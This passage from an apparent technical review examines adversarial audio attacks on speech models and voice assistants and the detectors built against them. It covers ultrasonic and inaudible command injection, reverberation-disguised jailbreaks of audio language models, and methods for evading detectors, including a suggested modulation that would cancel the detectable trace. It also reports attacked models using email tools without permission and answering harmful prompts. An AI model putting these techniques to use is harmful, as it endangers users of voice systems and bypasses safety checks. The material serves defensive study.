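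These results support the argument that defenders should inspect spectrograms as well as listen to the audio, but they leave masked attacks largely untested, because none of the attacks that Travers and colleagues ran used a masking threshold. They also measured the penalised attack by its distance from the original spectrogram, which a real defender doesn't have. Halving that distance may help the attacker a great deal or not at all, depending on which feature of the spectrogram the detector measures.

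### Invisible changes to the spectrogram itself

Visual inspection can also miss attacks. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, treated spectrograms as images and attacked them with methods from image recognition. Their target was a small convolutional network that sorts music into ten genres. With mel spectrograms as input, the network's accuracy fell from 81.87% to 12.09%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. With ordinary STFT spectrograms, it fell from 75.84% to 11.58%.

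Koerich and colleagues describe the altered spectrograms as visually indistinguishable from the originals. They support this with an example rather than a test on viewers, but the claim is plausible. If an image covers a range of 80 decibels and the attacker moves every cell up or down by 1 decibel, each change is one eightieth of the brightness scale, and no region becomes brighter overall. But the network can add up thousands of tiny changes that all favour the wrong genre.

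The same changes are easier to notice as sound. Changing a cell by one decibel changes its amplitude by about 12%, so rebuilding the audio would produce noise roughly 18 decibels below the music. Koerich and colleagues rebuilt the sound from their altered STFT spectrograms, using the phase of the original recordings. The noise averaged 15 decibels below the music for one of their attacks and 20 for the other. All four people who compared the clips heard a difference in every pair, and most described it as a small background noise. A perturbation can thus be audible even when it is invisible in a spectrogram, which is the reverse of what a masked attack aims for.

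The rebuilt clips also fooled a different network that works directly on waveforms, cutting its accuracy from 78% to 28% with the more effective of the two attacks. Koerich and colleagues did not test the first network on new spectrograms computed from the rebuilt clips. An altered set of magnitudes usually doesn't match any real waveform exactly, so some of the changes may not survive the conversion to sound and back.

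Travers and colleagues list this attack among those their symmetry test detects, but the test has nothing to compare in Koerich and colleagues' images, because they contain no mirrored copy. The STFT images have 257 frequency bins, which is one half of a 512-point transform plus the middle bin, and the mel images have 64 bands.

An attacker needs access to the step between the audio and the model to alter the spectrogram directly. Attackers can get this access when an app computes the spectrogram on the user's phone and sends it to a server, because a modified app can send anything. A service can prevent this by accepting only audio and computing the spectrogram on its own servers.

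## Ultrasonic commands and the low-frequency trace they leave

The attacks described so far use sounds that cause the model to make mistakes, whereas an ultrasonic attack exploits the microphone. The attacker plays a spoken command shifted above 20 kilohertz, too high for people to hear, and distortion in the microphone shifts it back down. The recording then contains a real command, such as "Alexa, open the garage door", which the speech recogniser transcribes correctly.

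Tests that check whether a transcript changes easily are of little use against ultrasonic commands. Filtering or re-encoding clear speech rarely changes its transcript, so WaveGuard's two transcripts would probably match. A detector has to find evidence of how the sound got into the recording.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

A microphone's output is nearly proportional to the sound pressure at audible frequencies, but strong ultrasound adds a small squared term:

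output = A₁·s(t) + A₂·s(t)²

Here s(t) is the sound pressure, and A₂ is much smaller than A₁. Squaring a signal creates new frequencies. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two tones at 38 and 40 kilohertz. The square of their sum contains tones at 76, 78 and 80 kilohertz, and another at 2 kilohertz, the difference between the two. The microphone's low-pass filter removes all but the 2-kilohertz tone, so the microphone records a tone that nobody in the room could have heard.

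To send speech, the attacker uses the command m(t) to vary the strength of a steady ultrasonic tone of frequency f, called the carrier:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

Because cos²(2πft) equals ½ + ½cos(4πft), half of the squared term moves to twice the carrier frequency, where the filter removes it. The other half is

(A₂/2) · (1 + m(t))² = A₂/2 + A₂ · (m(t) + m(t)²/2)

The constant A₂/2 makes no sound, and the factor A₂ only sets the volume. This leaves the command m(t) and a weaker by-product, m(t)²/2. If the command peaks at 0.5, the by-product peaks at 0.125, which is usually too weak to interfere with speech recognition.

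*DolphinAttack* (2017) showed that ultrasonic commands work on Siri, Google Now, Alexa and other assistants. The commands started a FaceTime call, put a phone into airplane mode and changed the navigation in an Audi. Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) independently showed that such commands worked on an Android phone from 3 metres on every attempt and on an Amazon Echo from 2 metres on 80% of attempts.

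The range was short because loudspeakers have a squared term too. If the attacker turns up the power, the loudspeaker itself plays the command aloud. Roy and colleagues avoided this by putting the carrier and the command on separate speakers, so that neither recreates m(t) by itself. They also divided the command's frequencies among six groups of speakers to keep the remaining leakage below the threshold of hearing. With 61 small speakers and 6 watts, they could wake an Echo about half the time from 24 feet (7.3 metres). Closed doors and windows stopped the attack.

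### Why the carrier is missing from the file

A steady tone at 40 kilohertz would be conclusive evidence, but speech software usually works with files that contain nothing above 8 kilohertz. Recording hardware filters out frequencies too high for its sampling rate before sampling, because they would otherwise reappear as false lower ones. A tone that gets past the filter appears at a frequency equal to its distance from the nearest multiple of the sampling rate. At 48,000 samples a second, a 32-kilohertz carrier appears at 16 kilohertz.

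Some filters let a strong carrier through. In *MicGuard*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) attacked several devices with a 32-kilohertz carrier and found a straight line at 16 kilohertz in spectrograms from an iPhone Xr and two dedicated recorders. Converting such a recording to 16,000 samples a second removes the line, so a defender who receives only the converted file needs a trace at lower frequencies.

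### A trace below the pitch of the voice

The by-product m(t)²/2 supplies one. Suppose the command is a single vowel-like tone with pitch p and a loudness a(t) that changes slowly:

m(t) = a(t) · cos(2πpt)

m(t)²/2 = a(t)²/4 + (a(t)²/4) · cos(4πpt)

The last term is an octave above the pitch, where one of the voice's own harmonics hides it. The term a(t)²/4 has no pitch. It varies with the square of the loudness, and the loudness of speech changes from syllable to syllable, so most of the term's energy is at a few hertz. Each of a voice's many harmonics contributes a slow term of this kind. Ordinary speech has almost no energy below 50 hertz, because even deep voices have a higher pitch than that.

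| Loudness of the tone, a | Slow term, a²/4 | Slow term relative to the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | −18 dB |
| 0.25 | 0.0156 | −24 dB |
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | −32 dB |

Halving the loudness of the command cuts the trace to a quarter, so an attacker can weaken the trace by making the command small compared with the carrier. The attacker then needs a stronger carrier to deliver the command at the same volume. Reducing the ratio of command to carrier from 0.5 to 0.1 requires a carrier about 2.2 times as strong.

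The usual spectrogram settings hide this trace. With 25-millisecond frames, only the bins at 0 and 40 hertz lie below 50 hertz, and the window spreads energy from a 100-hertz voice into them. Frames of 200 milliseconds give bins 5 hertz apart and keep the voice out of those below 50. A standard set of 20 mel bands also hides the trace, because its lowest band mixes the trace with the voice's pitch. Conventional telephone lines, which carry almost nothing below 300 hertz, remove the trace, as does any software that filters out low rumble.

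### Three measurements on one recording

Roy and colleagues tried simpler ideas before settling on a detector. Measuring the total energy below 50 hertz gave false alarms from fans, air conditioners and wind, and it missed quiet attacks. Comparing microphones 7.3 centimetres apart worked well at first, because air absorbs ultrasound faster than audible sound, but two beams from opposite directions evened out the difference. They also considered removing the by-product mathematically and checking whether the transcript changed, but dropped the idea because the cleaned-up command always produces the same transcript.

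Their final detector, LipRead, combines three measurements:

1. The power below 50 hertz.
2. The correlation over time between the power in roughly the lowest 20 hertz and the power at the voice's pitch. LipRead skips the moments when the pitch is weaker than average, where noise would dominate.
3. The amplitude skew, which is the ratio of the largest positive peaks to the largest negative ones, averaged over the top 10%.

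The correlation distinguishes an attack from fan noise, which doesn't get louder when someone speaks. The skew arises because m(t)²/2 is never negative. A command that swings between −0.5 and 0.5 comes out between −0.375 and 0.625, so the ratio of its positive peak to its negative peak is 1.67 instead of 1. But natural speech isn't perfectly symmetrical either, and Roy and colleagues found only a narrow margin between attacks and natural speech on skew alone.

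LipRead treats the three numbers as a point in space and uses an ellipsoid as the boundary between attacks and ordinary speech. Roy and colleagues chose the ellipsoid by comparing error rates on attacks and ordinary commands, so it depends on attack data, although they say the method needs no training. The defender only has to choose the ellipsoid once, not for each device.

The researchers collected five hours of spoken commands and seven hours of ultrasonic ones, using Samsung S6 phones and common microphone chips. Against attackers who did not try to hide the trace, the detector had 98% precision and 99% recall. Over all attacks, including disguised ones, it had 97% precision and 98% recall. The researchers also played 130 household noises at 50 to 80 decibels, with the voice fixed at 65. Recall stayed close to 100%, but false alarms increased when the noise was much louder than the voice.

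If the 97% precision applies to the whole collection and the clips were of similar length, LipRead flagged about 4% of ordinary commands. At that rate, a household speaker that receives 25 ordinary commands a day would refuse about one of them.

### Attackers who try to erase the trace

Roy and colleagues assumed that attackers would know about the detector. An attacker could try to cancel the slow term inside the microphone by playing its opposite as a real low-frequency sound. Roy and colleagues consider precise cancellation almost impossible, because low-frequency sound and ultrasound travel through a room differently and the attacker can't measure either path.

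Timing may be less of an obstacle than that suggests. A 20-hertz wave is about 17 metres long, so a 28-centimetre error in distance shifts it by only 6 degrees, which still allows a reduction of about 20 decibels. The volume is harder to match. It has to be within about 10% for the same reduction, and it depends on the microphone's squared term and on how much ultrasound the air absorbs. The attacker also needs a loudspeaker that can produce frequencies this low.

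The attacker can instead use noise to weaken the correlation. If the command occupies the range from 40 to 44 kilohertz, the attacker can add unrelated frequencies from 44 to 46. The microphone's squared term turns these into low-frequency energy that doesn't follow the voice. This lowers the correlation but raises the power below 50 hertz, and LipRead measures both. Roy and colleagues made 4,000 attempts to lower both at once, 3,500 with random noise and 500 with more deliberate distortions, and compared them with 450 ordinary spoken words. Most attempts were clearly distinguishable from the spoken words, but some came close enough that the researchers added the skew measurement.

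The formula for the recording suggests another attack, which isn't among the distortions named in the LipRead paper. The microphone squares the strength of the carrier. If the attacker varies that strength as √(1 + m(t)) instead of 1 + m(t), squaring gives exactly 1 + m(t), with no by-product to detect. But the square root creates extra ultrasonic frequencies that a loudspeaker would have to reproduce, and small ultrasonic speakers often cover only a narrow band. Some of the trace would therefore return, but it isn't clear that it would be enough for LipRead to detect.

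Roy and colleagues say that they have no proof of security and that their detector, LipRead, works only for voice. The second limit matters because, by 2024, attackers were also using ultrasound to carry optimised perturbations, which have neither the pitch nor the lopsided waveform of a spoken command. LipRead caught fewer than half of these, and fewer than a third when the attackers also kept its three measurements close to normal values.

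### Learning only what ordinary recordings look like

*DolphinAttack* proposed a classifier trained on labelled recordings. Such classifiers detect unfamiliar attacks poorly. Ultrasound makes this worse because each microphone model distorts it differently, so a defender would need attack recordings from every device.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Normality is Enough*, avoid the problem by training only on ordinary recordings. Their detector, NormDetect, compresses features of the spectrum over time into a short description. It replaces this description with the most similar ones it has stored from ordinary audio, then rebuilds the spectrum from them. An ordinary recording changes little in this process, while an attack becomes more like ordinary speech. The detector scores a recording by the difference between its original and rebuilt spectra.

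On 383,320 test samples from 24 smart devices, NormDetect had an average AUC of 0.995 and an equal error rate of 2.23%. The test was much broader than LipRead's and covered the variation between devices that makes labelled training difficult. At the equal-error threshold, though, the detector would flag about 22,000 of every million ordinary commands.

MicGuard takes the same approach and extends it to commands sent by laser or radio interference. It first looks for the carrier's straight line, which settles some cases quickly. It then divides the spectrogram into small patches and computes the entropy of each one:

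entropy = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the patch's energy in cell i. A patch of 16 cells has an entropy of 0 if one cell holds all the energy and 4 if the energy is spread evenly. Speech concentrates its energy in harmonics, whereas signals forced through a microphone's circuits leave a more disordered pattern. MicGuard compares the resulting map with those of 2,438 clips from LibriSpeech, a public collection of read English.

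Liu and colleagues tested the system on 16 devices, with 333,655 injected recordings and 31,844 ordinary ones. The average AUC was 0.988. In a separate comparison of designs, the full system missed 0.6% of attacks and flagged 0.9% of ordinary clips. When they replaced the entropy maps with plain spectrogram magnitudes, it missed 23% of attacks and flagged 32% of ordinary clips. The detector was the same, so knowing what normal audio looks like helps only if the features show how attacks differ from it. The main test took place in a quiet office with the attacking equipment 15 centimetres from the device. Background speech at 70 decibels lowered the average AUC to 0.959.

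Li and colleagues describe NormDetect as a universal model that doesn't rely on samples from specific devices, but Liu and colleagues list it among the detectors that require data from the device they protect. A manufacturer could settle the disagreement for its own products by testing NormDetect on a phone that supplied none of the training data.

Neither approach relies only on the energy below 50 hertz, so an attack that cancels that trace might still be detected. Liu and colleagues argue that even an attack optimised against MicGuard would fail, because the microphone always leaves disorder in the recording, but they offer no experiment to support this.

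### Silent prompts to language models

More recent attacks work from farther away or through solid surfaces. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) describes a device that reaches voice assistants from up to 8.85 metres away, using a material whose fine structure steers sound. The paper's formula for the recorded signal contains the same squared term, so the attack should also leave the low-frequency trace. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) send commands through solid surfaces to get past obstacles that block sound in the air.

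Some recent defences work on the sound before it is recorded. *SUAD* also proposes a defence that plays its own ultrasonic signal to scramble hidden commands while leaving normal speech intact. *MetaGuardian* (2025) uses a structured material as a physical filter for attacks between 16 and 40 kilohertz. Both need more than software that inspects a file, but they can stop an attack without recognising it.

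*Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the method to send language models jailbreaks, prompts worded to get round a model's safety rules, at frequencies between 17 and 22 kilohertz. Ordinary loudspeakers can play this range, and most adults hear little or nothing in it. Thirty-two listeners tried to tell background sound with a hidden prompt from background sound alone, and they were right between 47.5% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the background.

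With the loudspeaker one metre from the microphone, Grok-4 answered 78% of the prompts instead of refusing, and at four metres it answered 76%. GLM-4-Voice, which takes audio directly, answered 98%. It scored 81% on a stricter measure that also considers whether the answer was specific and convincing. Qwen-Omni-Turbo, another audio language model, answered 58%.

Ling and colleagues do not report running LipRead or NormDetect on their recordings, and there appear to be no published results for either detector on the two 2025 attacks. They discuss a different check, comparing the recovered command with any near-ultrasound left in the recording. A Redmi Note 12 preserved enough of that band for the check to work in principle. An iPhone 14 Pro and a separate HIKVISION microphone filtered it out, leaving nothing to compare with the command.

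LipRead doesn't need that band, and the formula suggests that it would be worth trying. Ordinary modulation puts a copy of the command on each side of the carrier, and Ling and colleagues transmit only one. For a tone of loudness a, sent with a carrier of strength 1, the microphone then records

m(t) + a²/2

plus a constant. The slow term is twice as large as with ordinary modulation. Ling and colleagues also adjust the command's spectrum in advance to compensate for the microphone and the room, but adjusting the spectrum alone can't remove a term that the microphone creates afterwards. Whether the trace is still measurable after a phone has processed the recording could be checked by applying LipRead's three measurements to recordings like theirs.

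## Attacks on audio language models that pass as reverberation

In AudioHijack, which Chen and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, the attacker alters a recording in advance so that the model follows the attacker's instruction. The victim then gives the file to the model, so the attacker doesn't need the nearby loudspeaker that an ultrasound attack requires. The user might ask an assistant to transcribe a meeting or identify a song, and the attacker cannot see or change that request.

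Chen and colleagues tested 13 open models and six kinds of misbehaviour, from refusing harmless requests to using tools such as email without permission. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the misbehaviour. The attacker needs the weights of the target model or of a close relative. Clips that had worked on open models also worked 52% to 98% of the time on one Microsoft and one Mistral voice service built on nearly the same models. On a larger Mistral model with a different language model inside, they worked 14% to 65% of the time. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* reports that the team also injected sound into a live voice chat, but the tests in the paper used files.

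An attacker usually needs a fairly strong perturbation to make a model produce a chosen sentence whatever the user asks. If the perturbation is additive, people may hear it as noise and a defender may see it in a spectrogram. AudioHijack disguises the perturbation as room reverberation.

### What a room does to a recording

If someone pops a balloon in a room, a microphone picks up a sharp spike followed by fading echoes. That recording is the room's impulse response, h. Any other sound in the room behaves like a long series of tiny pops, each of which sets off its own copy of h, and the microphone picks up the total:

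y(n) = Σ h(j) · x(n − j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, J − 1

Here x is the original sound, y is the sound with echo and J is the length of the response in samples. This operation is convolution. The table compares it with adding a faint hiss. The convolution uses the response 1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.25, which adds an echo at half strength after two samples and another at quarter strength after four.

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
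|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With echo | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| With hiss | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Each value in the echo row is a weighted sum of samples from the recording, so if those samples are all zero, the value is zero whatever weights the attacker chooses. Convolution therefore adds nothing to a silence except the tail of the last sound. If the response is 0.2 seconds long, the tail ends 0.2 seconds after the speech does.

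Real pauses contain faint background noise, which the filter also changes. If it strengthens the band from 7 to 8 kilohertz by 2 decibels, the energy that MEH-FEST measures in the pauses grows by a factor of 1.6. That would push a clip over the detector's threshold only if the clip was already close to it.

In a spectrogram, a response much shorter than one frame has a simple effect:

Y(m, k) ≈ H(k) · X(m, k)

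where H(k) is the strength of the response at frequency k. On a decibel scale, multiplying becomes adding, so each row of the spectrogram gets brighter or darker by the same amount from start to finish. A longer response also smears each sound to the right. With a 10-millisecond hop, a response of 0.2 seconds reaches across about 20 frames and partly fills the short gaps between syllables. Real rooms do the same.

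AudioHijack uses a separate response for each 0.2-second stretch of the recording. The search starts from the measured response h₀ of a real room and adjusts every copy of it. The attack blends the edges of neighbouring stretches and restores the original loudness. A penalty in the loss keeps the result close to a natural echo:

‖x̂ − x∗h₀‖

Here x̂ is the altered recording and x∗h₀ is the original with the real room's echo. At 16,000 samples a second, a 15-second clip has 75 stretches, each with a response of 3,200 numbers. The total is 240,000 numbers, the same as the number of samples in the clip. The attacker therefore has about as much freedom as with an additive perturbation, so the penalty must account for much of the resemblance to a real room.

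A real room's response hardly changes unless someone or something moves, but AudioHijack's response changes five times a second. A detector could in principle look for those changes, but it would have to estimate the response from the speech alone, precisely enough to notice differences nearly 30 decibels weaker than the recording. Chen and colleagues did not try this.

### Filters with only 64 settings

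A filter can fool some models even when the attacker has far fewer values to choose. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that sets one gain for each mel band and keeps it fixed for the whole clip. The attacker chooses 128 gains for one of the two networks attacked and 64 for the other. Each gain lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, every band changes by less than 1 decibel, a smaller change than switching microphones would often cause.

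Dettmer and colleagues attacked classifiers that recognise everyday sounds, single spoken words or musical instruments, and found them highly vulnerable even at small values of ε. In five of the six combinations of network and dataset, their gradient search found significantly more damaging filters than random guessing.

These results show that an attacker can make a classifier fail just by changing the tonal balance, without adding any sound. They do not show that such a simple filter could make a language model say a chosen sentence, because Dettmer and colleagues tested no language models and counted any wrong answer as a success. They also altered mel spectrograms instead of recordings. They say that small changes are not easily noticeable, but they ran no listening test and call for one.

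They tested no detectors either, and it is hard to see what a spectrogram check could measure, because a steady change of 1 decibel in some bands looks like the effect of a slightly different microphone. Training on filtered examples worked better. It made one of the networks much more robust and only slightly less accurate on unaltered clips, though training took up to ten times as long.

### Comparing the spectrograms

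Chen and colleagues compared their convolutional perturbations with two additive ones, using five recordings each of speech, music and other sounds. One additive attack capped the largest change to any sample, and the other penalised the total energy of the perturbation. They point out irregular patches of high energy in the spectrograms of both additive attacks, which they say often sound like electronic noise. The convolutional attack's spectrogram looks much cleaner and closely resembles that of the same recording with ordinary reverberation.

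The table gives their measurements for speech. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the recording with the perturbation, so higher is better. Cepstral distance measures how much the cepstral features changed, so lower is better. PESQ predicts how listeners would rate the quality of the speech, from about 1 to 4.5, and STOI predicts how intelligible it is, from 0 to 1.

| Perturbation | Signal-to-noise ratio | Cepstral distance | PESQ | STOI |
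|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, capped | 9.87 dB | 8.36 | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Additive, penalised | 22.15 dB | 5.56 | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| Convolutional | 29.27 dB | 4.16 | 3.16 | 0.92 |

The capped perturbation has about 32% of the recording's amplitude, the penalised one 8% and the convolutional one 3%. These figures are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues compared the additive clips with the original recording and the convolutional clips with a reverberated copy of it, which they describe as the fair comparison. The convolutional attack's 29.27 decibels therefore exclude the echo itself and count only the attacker's departures from it.

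The echo can be the larger change. If all the echoes together had a tenth of the energy of the direct sound, the signal-to-noise ratio against the original would be about 10 decibels, close to that of the capped additive attack. The choice of reference is reasonable for judging whether a listener would suspect anything, because someone who has never heard the original has no reason to find an echo strange. It does not support the claim that the change is imperceptible. Travers and colleagues' word "plausible" fits better, but even that lacks direct evidence, because Chen and colleagues used automatic scores instead of human listeners.

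The additive figures also depend on the attacker's choices. A lower cap would have given a higher signal-to-noise ratio, but probably a less reliable attack. Chen and colleagues kept the other settings the same for all three methods but do not report the additive attacks' success rates in this comparison, so it is unclear whether the three methods were equally effective.

For other sounds, the cepstral distance was lower still, at 2.37, which the paper attributes to frequent silences in those recordings. Convolution does leave silences unchanged, but the two additive attacks, which should do more damage in silence, also had their lowest cepstral distances on these sounds. The recordings may have been easier to attack.

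### A perturbation that its designers call subtle

WhisperInject, another attack on audio language models, is additive and much stronger. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, Dingeto, Kwon and colleagues (2026) hid it in harmless spoken phrases, such as a question about the weather, to make the model produce content it would normally refuse to produce. With full knowledge of the model, they succeeded in 46% to 81% of attempts on average, depending on the set of requests and the method of judging success.

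They also compared their own altered clips with the original and found the waveform plots visually indistinguishable. The mel spectrograms closely resembled the original's, and a map of the differences showed a structured, low-strength pattern spread over many frequencies. They describe the perturbations as subtle at every level of analysis.

Their numbers suggest otherwise. They capped the perturbation at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, 100 times FAKEBOB's cap. Even if the speech used the full range, a perturbation at the cap would peak only 14 decibels below it. STOI was 0.70, lower than for the noisiest of the three methods in Chen and colleagues' table, although the recordings and models were different.

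In the listening test, six people heard the clips and answered whether each one sounded like "How's the weather today?" They always said yes. This shows that the words remained recognisable to people who already knew what they were. It does not show whether the changes to the audio were subtle, because someone can recognise a sentence through a good deal of hiss. Asking whether each clip sounded normal would have tested that.

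Dingeto and colleagues tested no detectors, but this perturbation looks like a good target for a spectrogram check. If its samples were spread evenly between the limits and it resembled white noise, it would be about 425 times as strong as the faintest noise that MEH-FEST's threshold can detect. The carrier phrase was also synthetic speech, which usually has very quiet pauses. But the optimised perturbation may avoid the pauses or the top band, so its energy there would need to be measured. The difference map isn't enough for this because its mel scale shows the top band in little detail.

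### Two detectors with opposite blind spots

Chen and colleagues based AudioHijack's convolution on AdvReverb, an attack that some of them published in 2024. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, a 2025 student poster by Parveez at Purdue University Fort Wayne, compares four detectors on AdvReverb. Zesheng Chen, who designed MEH-FEST, was one of his supervisors.

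Parveez altered 113 clean recordings from LibriSpeech to attack wav2vec 2.0 and the base English version of Whisper. Besides AdvReverb, he used Carlini and Wagner's attack and projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method of making repeated small changes while limiting the total change. Two of the detectors measure only the sound. MEH-FEST uses the top of the spectrum, and the other adds up the energy at low frequencies. The remaining two test how the recogniser responds to added noise. One adds a fixed amount, and the other finds the smallest amount that changes the transcript. Each cell gives the AUC for wav2vec 2.0, then for Whisper.

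| Detector | Carlini and Wagner | PGD | AdvReverb |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEH-FEST | 1.00, 0.88 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.48, 0.53 |
| Low-frequency energy | 0.54, 0.52 | 0.51, 0.50 | 0.96, 0.96 |
| Added noise | 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Least noise | 0.99, 0.90 | 0.99, 0.97 | 0.99, 0.93 |

MEH-FEST does well against both additive attacks, even though neither leaves the random noise that FAKEBOB's search does. It does no better than guessing against AdvReverb. With 113 clips of each kind, chance alone typically moves the AUC about 0.04 away from 0.5, so both figures are consistent with guessing. This result is expected from how convolution affects the pauses.

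The low-frequency measurement has the opposite pattern. Parveez doesn't explain why AdvReverb raises low-frequency energy, and at least two possible reasons would limit the measurement's use. The first is that AdvReverb may make the whole clip louder. The detector adds up energy without correcting for loudness, so it would respond to any filter that does this. AudioHijack restores the original loudness, so it might not trigger the detector.

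All the unaltered clips were clean speech, so a detector that responded to ordinary reverberation would score just as well as one that responded to the attack. Such a detector would also flag people who call from a bathroom or a stairwell. A fair test would give the unaltered clips a natural echo of similar strength, as Chen and colleagues did when they measured distortion. Until someone runs that test, the AUC of 0.96 shows only that this measurement separates AdvReverb from clean recordings.

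Running both measurements would take very little computation, and together they cover all three attacks in the table. An attacker who knows about them could design the filter to weaken the low frequencies, which carry little speech below the pitch of the voice. The poster includes no adaptive attacks.

Parveez's measurements also support the point about the choice of reference. AdvReverb had the lowest signal-to-noise ratio of the three attacks on both recognisers, at 15.5 and 18.7 decibels, compared with 18.9 to 24.7 for the additive attacks. Parveez doesn't name the reference in the poster, but it was presumably the unaltered recording. The PESQ scores were about the same for all three. By these measures, a reverberation attack changes the recording at least as much as an additive one, and its advantage is that the change looks and sounds natural.

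### Looking for fragility in a language model

Adding noise detected AdvReverb perfectly in Parveez's test, but similar methods failed on AudioHijack. Chen and colleagues tested AudioHijack against four transformations from WaveGuard, a detector that compares a recogniser's transcripts before and after changing the audio. Quantisation, resampling, filtering and linear predictive coding all gave AUCs below 0.6.

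They had to replace part of the detector. A language model can answer the same question in many ways, so the number of changed letters means little. They compared the model's probabilities for the next token instead:

D = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), where KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here p and q are the probabilities before and after the transformation. With only two possible tokens, if the probabilities move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, D is about 0.08. If they move to 0.5 and 0.5 instead, D is about 0.88.

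A harmless change to an ordinary clip can produce a large D by shifting probability among possible first words of the answer, such as "The", "This" and "It", without changing the meaning. Chen and colleagues believe that models are overconfident about adversarial audio, and a very confident prediction may barely change when the sound changes slightly. A detector that treats a large D as a sign of attack could then give ordinary clips higher scores than adversarial ones.

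They say the results were poor because the distortions probably don't remove a convolutional perturbation and because the probabilities are too unstable to reveal one. They don't report how often the attack still worked after each distortion, so their results can't show how much each reason contributed. If the attack usually failed, a defender could ask the model the same question about the original and distorted clips and check whether the answers differ in meaning. Parveez's results suggest that noise can break convolutional perturbations, at least against speech recognisers. AudioHijack may be more robust because it searches for a perturbation that works with many different user requests.

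The test also left out mel inversion, the most robust of WaveGuard's five transformations. So it shows that four distortions combined with one measure of change detect AudioHijack poorly, but not that WaveGuard's approach fails on audio language models.

Hiding some of the audio tokens from the model worked better than distorting the sound. With the same measure D, AUCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.85 and were higher when fewer tokens were hidden. The equal error rates were 21% to 36%, so even the best setting would wrongly flag about one ordinary clip in five.

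Two defences did not alter the audio. The first, warning the model in its prompt with an example of an attack, lowered the success rate by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour. The second, asking the model whether its answer matched the user's request, caught 28% of attacks, with a false positive rate of 4%. It rarely caught attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it couldn't hear, since such answers look like ordinary failures.

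Chen and colleagues used spectrograms to show how natural their clips look, but they did not run a dedicated spectrogram detector on them, such as MEH-FEST, a low-frequency measurement or a trained classifier. The closest evidence is Parveez's results for AdvReverb, a related attack on a different kind of model.

In long recordings, a spectrogram detector would also have to find the altered part. Chen and colleagues hid a 15-second attack in clips of up to ten minutes. In the ten-minute clips it made up 2.5% of the sound and still succeeded 58% of the time against one small model. Averaging a measurement over a whole ten-minute file would dilute the trace forty times, so a defender should examine short sections separately. An echo that starts partway through a recording and stops 15 seconds later could be a clue, but the attacker can remove this clue by adding ordinary reverberation to the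 rest of the recording.

### Inspecting the model's attention

The most accurate detector looks inside the model. When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token influences the result. Chen and colleagues noticed that their attack worked when the model gave enough attention to the altered audio and failed when the user's request drew it away. They therefore added a term to the attacker's loss:

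max(κ − W, 0)

where W is the average attention on the audio and κ is the level that the attacker wants it to reach, normally 0.015.

The detector measures the resulting imbalance by subtracting the attention on the user's request from the attention on the audio in every part of the model. It then reduces the differences to a few numbers and uses a linear classifier to separate attacks from ordinary clips. Its precision was 0.98 and its recall 0.93.

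Chen and colleagues then lowered κ to 0.01 to imitate an attacker who knows about the detector. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector's precision dropped to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, so the share of attacks it missed rose from 7% to 31%. If the test sets had equal numbers of attacks and ordinary clips, its false positive rate rose from about 1.9% to 7.7%. Even 1.9% is high for a service that processes many clips.

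A determined attacker could probably do better than this. In a separate test on one model, leaving out the attention term lowered the attack's success rate by only 1 to 14 percentage points when the search used many different requests. The audio still gained attention during that search, so some trace would probably remain. An attacker with the model's weights could also add the detector's score to the loss, as attackers have done with many earlier detectors. Chen and colleagues did not test that.

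The detector needs labelled attacks for training and access to the model's attention weights, so only the company that runs the model can use it.

### A defence in selected mel bands

*ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds a perturbation of its own rather than filtering out the attacker's. The defender optimises a single pattern to make the model refuse harmful requests, then adds it to the mel spectrogram of every clip before the model processes it.

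A pattern that covers the whole spectrogram makes the model worse at understanding speech, so they choose the mel bands with a score:

s(b) = g_safe(b) / (g_speech(b) + c)

Here g_safe(b) measures how strongly a change in band b affects the model's tendency to refuse, g_speech(b) measures how strongly it affects transcription, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The defence changes only the 48 highest-scoring of the 128 bands. On the model Qwen2-Audio, the word error rate on ordinary speech was 6.9% without the defence, 8.7% with it and 26.9% when the pattern covered all the bands.

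Jin and colleagues tested six attacks on four models. Three of the attacks optimise the sound: AdvWave, its variant AdvWave-P and an attack by Gupta and colleagues. The other three rely on the wording of the request. The table gives success rates averaged over the four models.

| Attack | No defence | Added noise | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvWave | 53.5% | 15.0% | 4.6% |
| AdvWave-P | 68.5% | 22.4% | 7.8% |
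| Gupta and colleagues | 29.3% | 15.4% | 1.9% |
| Three wording attacks, average | 32.9% | 33.2% | 24.4% |
| All six, average | 41.6% | 25.4% | 14.6% |

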